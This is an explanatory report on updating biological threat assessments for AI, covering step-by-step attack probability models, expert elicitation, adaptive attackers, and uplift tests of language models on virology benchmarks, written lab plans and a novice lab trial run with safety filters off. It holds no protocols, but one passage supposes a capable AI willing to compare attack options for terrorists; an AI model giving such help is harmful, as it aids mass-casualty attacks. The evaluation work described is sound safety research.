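# Revising biological threat assessments for AI-enabled attacks, and sharing information between AI developers and security agencies

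## Biological threat assessment and what AI changes

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism, or of a toxin that a living thing produces, to harm people, animals or crops. Such attacks have been rare, but governments still try to judge who might attempt one, how they might do it, how likely an attempt is and what its effects would be. This reasoned judgement is called a threat assessment. It is based on a threat model, which is the set of actors, routes and steps that the analysts consider. AI affects both, because some AI systems can explain biology to people who never studied it, and others help specialists design molecules and even whole genomes.

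### What an assessment contains

Most assessments have four parts. Intent is what an actor wants and whether a biological weapon would help achieve it. Capability covers knowledge, skill, money and equipment. Opportunity is the access a capable actor needs to attempt an attack, such as a source of material, a place to work unnoticed or a poorly protected target. Consequence is the harm an attack would cause, which depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, because a country with good disease surveillance and stocks of medicine would suffer less from the same attack.

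Agencies label these parts differently. MI5's *Threat Levels*, the British domestic security service's public guide to its terrorism threat ratings, lists capability and intentions, along with the timescale of a possible attack and the available intelligence. In testimony to a House committee, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) described a national assessment that combined threat, vulnerability and consequence. In that assessment, "threat" covers both intent and capability, while "vulnerability" overlaps with opportunity.

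Intent is usually the hardest part to know. MI5 concedes that specific and reliable threat information is rare, and that most judgements rest on fragments. Analysts can study capability from outside, so assessments tend to emphasise it at the expense of intent. According to the National Research Council's review, DHS used a computer-based tool in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment to estimate the risk from the deliberate release of each of 28 agents. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, objected that the DHS process focused on severe scenarios and took little account of what was known about adversaries. On that view, the results could help a government plan a response but not decide how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other dangers. AI could easily bring the same imbalance back, because anyone can test a model's knowledge of virology but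 there is no comparable test for an extremist's plans.

### Who writes and uses one

The broadest public document in the United States is the Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), which the law requires. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the U.S. intelligence agencies for policymakers, the armed forces and domestic law enforcement, and it covers mainly the coming year. The March 2026 edition's few pages on weapons of mass destruction list bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genome editing as possible sources of new biological threats, but do not mention AI.

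*U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) recounts that American biodefence policy after 2001 called for periodic assessments specifically of the biological weapons threat. DHS delivered the first, which was classified, in 2006. It used the rankings in these assessments to choose the agents against which the government should develop and buy medicines and vaccines. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the research agenda at DHS's biodefence laboratory came mostly from gaps the assessments had exposed. An error in a threat assessment can therefore lead the government to stockpile the wrong drug for years.

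The American offices that assess biological threats are being reorganised. In its 2026 funding act, Congress dismantled the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction and moved its risk work to the Secretary's office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The administration had wanted that work moved to the cybersecurity agency. The U.S. Code gives the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center the lead in intelligence work on foreign biological threats, but in August 2025 its parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to fold the centre's core functions into other offices. A company that wants to report a worrying finding has to work out which office is now responsible.

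Britain has a steadier arrangement for terrorism in general. MI5's *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre* describes a body founded in 2003 that draws its experts from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. It sits inside MI5 but reaches its assessments independently. It warns departments and police forces of threats and sets the national threat level, which security practitioners use to decide what protection to put in place. That level covers all terrorism and includes no separate estimate of the biological threat. Denmark publishes something closer to a biological estimate. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) discusses the country's 2026 assessment of man-made biological threats, which addresses AI and is the first update since 2020.

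### Lone individuals, groups and states

Threat models commonly separate lone individuals, organised groups and states, because different things hold each of them back.

A lone attacker has few resources but also no accomplices who might talk. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and Senate offices, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths, according to Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026). The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert whose job provided the necessary skill, access and cover. Prompt antibiotic treatment for people who might have been exposed probably limited the toll.

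Most lone attackers do not fit this description. The U.S. Intelligence Community considers a lone offender living in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack there, but neither of its two examples, the attacks in New Orleans and in Boulder, Colorado, involved a biological weapon. Intent to kill is fairly common among such people, but very few have been able to do so with a pathogen.

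Groups can pool money and divide the work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried repeatedly to make and use biological weapons. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the sect had fewer than two dozen technical staff and a budget in the millions of dollars. The sect completed many of the necessary steps, but its biological attacks failed. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes organise themselves to avoid detection, which hampers learning. She cites Aum among cases suggesting that the mere prospect of a police visit or an inspection can make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy part of its stock.

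States have had the people and the time to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a vast programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used pharmaceutical work as cover, and Western governments learned its extent largely from defectors, the first of them in 1989. Yet the Soviet Union never used Biopreparat's weapons operationally, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out. The commentary attributes states' restraint in general to revulsion, the danger of an outbreak spreading back to the attacker, and the norms of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such arms. The restraint is incomplete. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to make and use traditional agents, and that most states with chemical or biological programmes have built them for limited purposes such as targeted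 killings.

A state that already has the capability may choose not to use it, but most individuals and small groups with murderous intent have lacked the means. A technology that supplies the means will therefore matter most for these individuals and groups, at least at first. For states, it is more likely to change what a well-funded programme could produce.

### Two kinds of AI and two worries

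General language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text and respond in ordinary language. They can explain a paper, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment went wrong, and people can use them without special training. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Evo 2, released in February 2025, learned from more than 128,000 genomes. Researchers build such tools to find drugs and understand disease, and people overwhelmingly use them for those purposes.

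The concern is that language models could widen access to existing knowledge, while design tools could help people create new biological agents or alter existing ones. The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), signed by scientists and policy specialists from several continents, describes these risks as lower barriers for attackers and a higher ceiling on harm, respectively. The signatories add that AI might weaken defences such as outbreak detection, which could make biological weapons look more useful to people who had dismissed them. If so, AI would affect intent as well as capability and consequence.

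*Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a report that the research organisation MITRE wrote for US intelligence, sorts biological agents into traditional, enhanced and novel. Traditional agents have a history as weapons or are naturally dangerous, and an individual or small team could in principle work with one. Enhancing an agent takes specialist training and equipment, and creating a novel one takes cutting-edge science and a great deal of money. Language models therefore matter mainly for traditional agents, which more people could work with but which also have the best-developed countermeasures. Design tools are relevant at the novel end of the range, where users usually have to be experts already.

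In early 2024, LaLonde and colleagues rated chatbots as roughly equal to a web search in some circumstances, and thought AI highly unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic new abilities. The first judgement soon went out of date. CSIS reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, and that by July the company had, as a precaution, placed a newer system in its "highly capable" category for biology. Doing well on a test is still far from producing a weapon, but the rapid change supports LaLonde and colleagues' advice to redo the analysis at least once a year.

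The two kinds of AI are also getting harder to tell apart. The AIxBio Global Forum says that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own, can read the literature, design experiments and interpret data, and that they have begun to connect with laboratory robots. An agent that could also run a design tool would let a less skilled user do some of the work that now takes a specialist. Assessors who treat access and design as separate problems could miss that combination.

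### Why hands-on skill carried so much weight

Scientific papers on dangerous organisms have been available for decades, but very few people have used them to make weapons. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and cannot be fully written down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of moving liquid from one container to another, the most basic act in a biology laboratory, which depends on feel and practice. AI changes the threat a great deal if the obstacle is information, but less if it is physical technique.

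Ouagrham-Gormley offers the strongest historical evidence for the second possibility. When Soviet scientists sent an anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the factory received samples and extensive written instructions. Production still took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment, expertise and conditions took three additional years of trials. No single recruit could have brought all the missing skill, because some of it belonged to individuals, some to teams that had worked together for years, and some to the habits of an organisation. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner cannot tell when an AI system's advice is wrong.

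Following this reasoning, assessors could focus on the small number of people and institutions with the right experience. LaLonde and colleagues also relied on it, listing tacit knowledge, materials and equipment among the obstacles for most would-be attackers. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this approach creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, which a language model can then supply. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in trial conversations they conducted.

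The evidence on each side does not fully answer the other's. Stepnogorsk was an attempt at industrial production for a superpower's arsenal, and someone planning a small, crude attack would not need to match it. The Norwegian case concerned explosives, where small chemical errors matter but nothing has to be kept alive. Accurate advice from a model in a conversation with experts does not show whether a novice could act on it. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the necessary skill can be written down, which probably varies with the step and the scale of the attack. CSIS describes a long decline in the staff that a weapons programme needs, from about 4,500 people in the American wartime effort to Aum's two dozen, but Aum's programme failed, which weakens the comparison.

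An assessor needs to find the limiting step, where most attempts would fail. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so help with an easy step barely changes the overall chance of success, while modest help at the limiting step could raise it a lot. Uplift, meaning how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with other available tools, is therefore worth measuring at particular steps and for particular kinds of people.

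### Evidence in two places

Much of the information needed for that measurement is held outside government. Developers, the companies that build and run advanced AI models, have the detailed results of their own tests, can examine how people use their services and know how often their safeguards fail. Security agencies (intelligence, domestic security and law enforcement bodies) hold threat information, which is what is known about the intentions, methods and targets of hostile actors. According to an essay in TIME, companies lack classified intelligence, and governments do not fully understand what AI systems can do.

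A developer may see an account asking a series of disturbing questions and be unable to tell whether the user is a graduate student or a member of a violent group. An agency may have watched that group for years without knowing that one of its members is learning from an AI model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities once confined to state programmes are becoming available to new actors. If so, the problem grows, because new actors are the least likely to be in an agency's files.

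LaLonde and colleagues note that academics built most biological design software and released it openly, and a tool that runs on the user's own computer sends no record of its use to anyone.

Agencies therefore have to revise their assessments, which means working out which steps AI makes easier, for whom and by how much, and what would justify changing the estimate again. Developers and agencies also have to share what they know, under rules that set who may pass on what, to whom and on what grounds. Sharing information carries its own risks, because a referral can put an innocent researcher under investigation and a careless briefing about the government's concerns could teach an attacker something useful.

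## Re-estimating an attack's chances step by step

An agency that already has a biological threat assessment can revise it for AI without starting again. A common method is to break each possible attack into steps, judge which steps AI makes easier, and work out how those changes affect the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to find the right numbers and to allow for attackers who change their plans.

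### From a list of attackers to an estimate

Analysts begin by listing pairs, each made up of a type of actor and a route. A route broadly describes what the attacker would use, how they would get it and how it would reach its victims. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, sorts possible attacks by the actor's skill and resources, the kind of agent, the means of acquiring it and the way it leads to harm, which may be deliberate release, an accident or blackmail. Analysts need to keep the pairs separate because the same AI system could make a large difference to a novice and none to a state laboratory.

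Each pair then needs its own sequence of stages. Five broad stages are enough for most purposes: intent, planning, acquisition, production and delivery. The analyst estimates the chance that an actor who reaches each stage will complete it. The stages with the lowest chances are the limiting steps. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives illustrative ratings for an unskilled actor, with coming up with a plan rated as easy, delivery as moderately difficult, and everything in between as likely to fail. On those ratings, an AI system that only helps people come up with plans should barely change the estimated chance of a successful attack.

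The analyst then asks at each stage whether AI gives the actor any uplift, and changes only the figures for stages where it does. Holding the other figures fixed lets the analyst see how much of any change in the total comes from AI, and which judgement to revisit if new evidence arrives.

The formula that combines the figures is:

*Expected successes a year = attempts a year × chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × … × chance of passing the last step, added up over all pairs of actor and route.*

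Suppose two people a year begin work on an attack by a particular route (all numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic). Half of them persist once the difficulties become clear. A fifth of those produce a workable plan, a tenth of the planners acquire what they need, a fifth of those manage production, and half of those deliver the attack. Each attempt's chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Two attempts a year give 0.002 expected successes a year, or about one every 500 years.

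| Change to the invented example | Attempts a year | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| One step twice as likely to succeed | 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Planning, acquisition and production each twice as likely to succeed | 2 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| The same, and twice as many attempts | 4 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

In the last row, an attack succeeds about once every 31 years, sixteen times the original rate, although no input has more than doubled. An assessor who looked at each change separately could reasonably call each one modest.

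Doubling the chance of passing any step doubles the attack's overall chance of success, whether the step was easy or hard. The limiting step matters because it has more room to improve. If half of all actors already pass a step, that share can at most double, but if only a tenth pass, it could rise tenfold.

Adding up the pairs can also show a change in who accounts for most of the risk. For example, a well-funded group that attempts an attack once every twenty years, with a one in ten chance of success, would add 0.005 expected successful attacks a year, more than the 0.002 from the individuals. If AI then doubled the individuals' chances at each of the three middle steps but did nothing for the group, the total would triple from 0.007 to 0.021, and the individuals' share of it would rise from less than a third to about three-quarters.

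### Steps that depend on each other

The formula is correct only if each probability describes the people who have passed all the earlier steps. An analyst can easily use the average for everyone by mistake, and the result can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

If a tenth of all actors can pass each of an attack's three steps, the overall chance of success still depends on how far the same actors pass every step. If passing one step is unrelated to passing another, then out of a thousand people who try, 100 get through the first step, ten of those get through the second and one gets through the third, for an overall chance of 0.001. But the same 100 people, the careful and persistent ones, may be able to pass all three, in which case the overall chance is 0.1.

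Dependence between steps also changes how much AI help raises the overall chance of success. If the three steps are independent, a tool that makes one of them trivial raises the overall chance tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. If the same 900 people fail at every step, the tool doesn't change the overall chance, because they would still need help with the other two. An assessor who assumes independence can therefore understate the starting risk, overstate the effect of a narrow tool, and miss how much a general assistant that helps with every step could do for an incapable person.

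Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. Righetti gives the example of a surgical procedure with 14 steps and a 3 percent chance of error at each. If the errors were independent, the whole procedure would go right about 65 percent of the time. But a surgeon who has just completed ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average, so the estimate for the eleventh should rise. Several experts who read a draft of the GovAI study similarly objected that terrorists who succeed at difficult laboratory work are likely to be better than most at staying hidden too. Righetti responded by raising the estimated chance of operational success for people who had already passed the laboratory step. This adjustment was a judgement call, and it matters less if laboratory success is mostly luck.

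### Adding harm and uncertainty

Risk also depends on how much harm successful attacks would cause, which the number of successes does not measure. Walsh defines risk as a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The analyst compares each scenario with a version in which the attacker also uses AI. If the consequence is the same in both, the difference in expected deaths comes entirely from the difference in probability.

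To try this out, Walsh used results from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people with internet access wrote answers to tasks covering the stages of an attack. Half of them also had a chatbot. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as chances of success, drew a score for each of five steps and multiplied them, and did this 10,000 times. The average overall chance was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. If a successful attack is assumed to kill 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,700.

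Those figures are not estimates of real danger, and Walsh does not present them as such. Writing an accurate plan is much easier than carrying it out, and the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The exercise is more useful as a warning that multiplying small differences, which might be due to chance, can produce a large difference in the final figure. An average improvement of around 28 percent at each of five steps more than triples the product.

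Consequence is often harder to estimate than probability, partly because the two are connected. A more severe disease may be harder for an attacker to obtain, and a more severe or unusual outbreak may bring a faster public health response. Walsh advised analysts in 2024 to assume, until someone showed otherwise, that AI-assisted engineering would produce outcomes no worse than traditional methods could. That assumption keeps the comparison manageable, but it excludes the possibility that worries many people most about biological design tools, which is that they could make outcomes worse. An assessor could repeat the comparison with a higher consequence and report both results.

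For contagious diseases, the average death toll also depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to very rare disasters. Righetti compared several estimates based mainly on natural epidemics and, after setting aside one higher estimate, found averages of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million deaths for an outbreak that had already killed 10,000 people. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Two analysts who agree on every step of an attack could therefore still differ several-fold in expected deaths if they give different weight to epidemics larger than any they have observed.

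Every input should therefore have a range as well as a central value. Suppose that each of the five step probabilities in the invented example could really be half or double its stated value. The answer would fall from 0.002 to about 0.00006 successes a year if all five are too high, and rise to 0.064 if all five are too low. Independent errors will partly cancel, so in a simulation that draws each step separately, the likely range would be roughly a fifth to five times the central figure. But errors often have a common cause. If experts overrate the difficulty of biology in general, they will have set several steps too low at once, and the wider range is more appropriate.

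### A study of lone actors and epidemics

Righetti applied the step method to one threat model, in which one person or a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill on that scale, and chose individuals and small groups partly because AI could help them more. The results are of little use for assessing state programmes or agents that do not spread from person to person.

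The study identifies three technical barriers. An attacker has to identify a pathogen that would spread, have the laboratory skill to make it, and manage the logistics, including getting materials and avoiding detection. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed did not think any one of these barriers would stop every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only when the holes line up.

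For each barrier, Righetti proposed a test result that would show AI had seriously weakened it:

- On laboratory skill, a randomised trial would have to find that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree to complete a demanding virology exercise within three months.
- On operations, such people would have to produce attack plans, with AI, that a panel appointed by the US national security community judged satisfactory.
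- On identifying a pathogen, an expert team working in a secure setting would have to produce a design that most of a similar panel thought likely to rival COVID-19.

The model multiplies six factors: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share of those would succeed operationally, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The study's summary tables label the operational factor as the share caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations and, for each scenario without new safeguards, reported a central result and a 90 percent range.

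| Scenario | Annual chance of a lone-actor epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capabilities | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Laboratory and operational thresholds crossed | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |
| All three thresholds crossed | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%) | 52,000 (about 4,000 to 985,000) |

In the second scenario, the number of people able to make a known virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups assumed to be less likely to attempt an attack. Righetti assumed that people with doctorates in laboratory biology were several times more likely to attempt one than other people, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success.

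Multiplying the study's central estimates separately for each group attributes nearly three-quarters of the starting risk to biologists with doctorates, but only about a fifth of the risk once AI crosses the first two thresholds. People with a science or engineering degree but no doctorate then account for around 60 percent. An agency that concentrated on laboratory insiders would therefore go from covering most of the risk to covering a minority of it.

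The size of the increase depends in part on two assumptions. Righetti doubled the share of non-specialists who would try, reasoning that more people attempt something when they expect it to work. Without that change, the same central estimates give an annual chance of about 0.7 percent instead of about 1.1 percent. Righetti left the operational factor unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the people newly passing the laboratory step. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither is based on measurement.

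Interactions of this kind can outweigh the separate effects. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share who would try was raised, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000.

An attack's chances also depend on whether the attacker persists. Righetti estimated from past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Most of the few novices who might succeed today would need at least six months, and most other would-be attackers have given up by then. AI would therefore have to make people competent within three to six months to change the overall rate much, which is harder than helping someone who would have kept going anyway.

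Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate had the first two thresholds raising the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, somewhat below Righetti's figures. These estimates support Righetti's less than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. The direction and rough size of the change seem more reliable than any single percentage.

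Evidence on intent is the weakest part of the estimate. For the toxin ricin, public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, a model built on public cases would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than thirty, even before accounting for AI. Security agencies, unlike developers, could narrow that gap using their own files.

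### Ratings instead of numbers

When the numbers are this uncertain, an agency may prefer categories. In Walsh's qualitative framework, an analyst rates each step as low, medium or high for the time, money, knowledge and resources it demands, and for the strength of the safeguards against it. The analyst uses those ratings to roughly judge the actor's chance of passing the step, then asks whether AI would move that chance into a higher category. A shift from low to medium at production deserves much more attention than further help with a step that was already easy.

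Walsh also suggested a way to update the framework that the US National Academies published in 2018 to rank concerns about synthetic biology. Assessors would list the organisms of interest and find the AI tools relevant to them. They would then judge how each tool affects the usability of the technology, the usefulness of the result as a weapon, the demands on the actor and the scope for defence. This would produce a revised ranking of concerns, which can help a government decide where to direct money and attention.

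Ranking by level of concern cannot show whether the overall danger has grown. Categories also hide compounding. Three steps could each become 50 percent more likely to succeed and still be rated "low," but together they would more than triple the attack's chance of success. One sensible approach is to use ratings to choose the few pairs that need close study, then estimate those numerically, with wide ranges.

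Testing directly whether a design tool can produce a more dangerous pathogen would mean making the pathogen and testing it. Walsh argues that nobody should do this merely to inform a risk analysis, because a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences. Assessors can instead use harmless substitutes or state the tool's ability as an untested assumption, so some uncertainty has to remain.

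In 2024, Walsh's framework also assumed that AI could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. Now that AI agents are in use, analysts need to check that assumption for each route. If a step is no longer needed, they should redraw the sequence rather than just lower that step's difficulty rating.

### Attackers who adapt

A deeper problem with the step method emerged in a dispute over the 2006 DHS bioterrorism assessment. That assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram of possible events from the decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts estimated a probability for each branch, including those where terrorists choose a target or an agent.

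In 2008 the National Research Council objected that DHS's assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. That approach suits natural disasters, but terrorists can observe a country's defences and look for a gap. For a problem this complex, the committee wrote, the chance of terrorists picking a given option "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

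Five of the committee's members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because any one combination of target and weapon can be unlikely even when an attack of some sort is quite likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations would show that.

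The main weakness of fixed probabilities of choice is that they don't account for attackers switching routes when defenses change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two routes each have a 1 percent chance of success and attackers divide evenly between them. If the government closes one route completely, an analyst using fixed probabilities will conclude that the risk has halved, because half the attempts now have no chance of success. But if the attackers notice and all switch to the open route, each attempt still has a 1 percent chance of success, so the risk has not fallen.

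AI could cause the same kind of switch in the other direction. If a new model makes one route much easier, some people who would have used another method, or no biological method, may move to it. The analyst then has to revise the estimated number of attempts as well as the step probabilities, and may also need to lower the estimate for the routes those people have abandoned.

Brown and Cox (2011) extended the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers research their options before they act, so the probabilities that guide them may differ from the defender's, even when the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee, so the paper does not independently confirm the committee's argument.

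DHS (2008) disagreed with this verdict in its reply to a draft of the review. It argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions, and had real, if incomplete, information about how those groups behave. It also argued that the alternative, a model in which terrorists always choose the most damaging option, becomes worst-case planning because it assumes that terrorists know which option that is. DHS said that the government's own consequence models could not always predict this, and that terrorists were unlikely to have models as good.

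Each side had a point. An expert's probability can reflect an adversary's thinking on the day the expert gives it, but it will not update by itself when defences or technology change. DHS was right that attackers can misjudge their options badly, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its biological programme. But that reply has probably become weaker, because it depended on terrorists lacking good analysis, and a capable AI system willing to compare options for them would supply some of it.

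DHS and the committee also disagreed about how to present results. DHS had reported the risk from each agent as a share of the total. The committee complained that this hid the size of the probabilities and consequences, while DHS answered that its customers in the White House wanted relative rankings. For AI, the committee's complaint is decisive, because if AI doubled the risk from every agent, the published shares would not change.

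DHS had the better case on how to handle uncertainty. The committee wanted experts to give a single probability for each event instead of a range, since the average result would be the same. DHS replied that without ranges, officials would have accepted a simple ranking from first to last as sound. A simpler calculation is welcome, but a reader deciding how much to spend needs to know whether first and fifth place can be told apart.

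The committee also found that the model of how disease spreads was more detailed than the available data could support, which gave a false impression of precision. DHS responded that the committee had reviewed the wrong model, one DHS was considering for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used this type of model for only six of its 28 agents. After the final report appeared, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to take up the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated.

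### Estimating what attackers will choose

Several methods try to deal with adaptation, and an agency can combine them with the step formula.

In scenario methods, analysts write out a set of specific attacks, rate how difficult each would be for the attacker and how much harm it would do, and give priority to those that are both easy and damaging. They account for AI by adjusting the difficulty ratings. They don't estimate the probability that an attacker will choose a particular attack, so they don't need data on intent, which nobody has. Officials can follow the reasoning without any mathematics. But the method depends on analysts thinking of the right scenarios, and it is poorly suited to representing connections between them, such as a safeguard that blocks three attacks at once.

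Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, models both attacker and defender. Parnell and colleagues described one of the committee's proposals, a model with three moves. The government invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the best response, and the government reacts with whatever its earlier investment has made available. The model calculates the probability of each attack from these choices, so the probability changes when the defences do. In the two-route example, such a model would have predicted the switch.

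As DHS pointed out, the model's weakness is that it requires information about what attackers want and believe, which is hard to observe. Analysts can partly address this by estimating how attractive each option looks to attackers and assuming that they choose more attractive options more often, though not always the best one. Analysts can then vary the assumed aims and beliefs to see which conclusions still hold. Conclusions that hold both for attackers seeking publicity and for those seeking mass death deserve more confidence.

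Both approaches still require expert judgement about how likely a given actor is to complete a given step. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting such judgements, in which people separately estimate defined quantities, give ranges and reasons, and reconsider after seeing what others said. Righetti's review followed this pattern. Participants gave a low and a high value for each factor and saw the result the model calculated from them. If they found that result implausible, they could give a different final estimate. They then read a summary of everyone's figures and arguments and could revise their own.

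The procedure reveals disagreement and often which factor is causing it, but it cannot supply knowledge that the participants lack. Righetti also drew on a larger survey of 46 subject experts and 22 forecasters. Some of their estimates of how many people would attempt such an attack were so high that Righetti suspected the respondents had misread the question, and gave more weight to comparisons with other kinds of violence. An agency will get better numbers by asking each group only about the steps it knows, such as asking virologists why experiments fail and counter-terrorism analysts how many extremists want to start an epidemic.

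## Weighing tests of how much AI helps

To revise a step estimate, an analyst needs to know how often a particular kind of person would pass that step with and without AI. Nobody can observe this in real attacks, so researchers test a substitute, such as exam questions, written plans, harmless laboratory work or design exercises on a computer. The analyst then has to judge how well the substitute matches the step. AI far outperforms experts in some tests and barely helps anyone in others, and much of this difference arises because the tests resemble different steps.

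### Answering questions and writing plans

Knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it in April 2025. The questions are so hard that experts average 22 percent, according to Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in 2026. A model can therefore score far above the experts and still get about four in ten questions wrong, and a novice couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

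Small differences between models on this test mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, so the two swapped places. The test is also becoming less useful as a warning, because Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, and its recent models have all scored more than twice that average.

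The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps its questions private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates averaged 38 percent. Models passed that level in early 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60 percent, which implies a top score of about 61 percent. AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. An analyst can reasonably use such scores to raise the estimate for planning, but they are poor evidence about production.

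Benchmarks also leave out the user, who has to ask the right questions and recognise a useful answer. Scale Labs, a research group at the company Scale AI, helped run a study in which novices did biosecurity tasks, all on a computer. Novices with AI consistently beat novices who had only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several sets of tasks. This is better evidence of uplift than a model's own score because it compares people with and without the tool.

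AISI made a similar comparison for written laboratory plans. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as a group using only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the bottom of that range is a substantial effect. AISI checked its scoring by having some AI-written plans carried out in a laboratory.

The figure is easy to misuse, however, because it applies to the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If a tenth of people could write a feasible plan without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the share to about 34 percent, or 3.4 times as many. If half could already do it, the share would rise to 82 percent, or 1.6 times as many. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, an article on the news site Transformer,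 described the result as making success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if success were very rare without AI. An analyst who put 4.7 directly into the step formula could overstate the effect several times over.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

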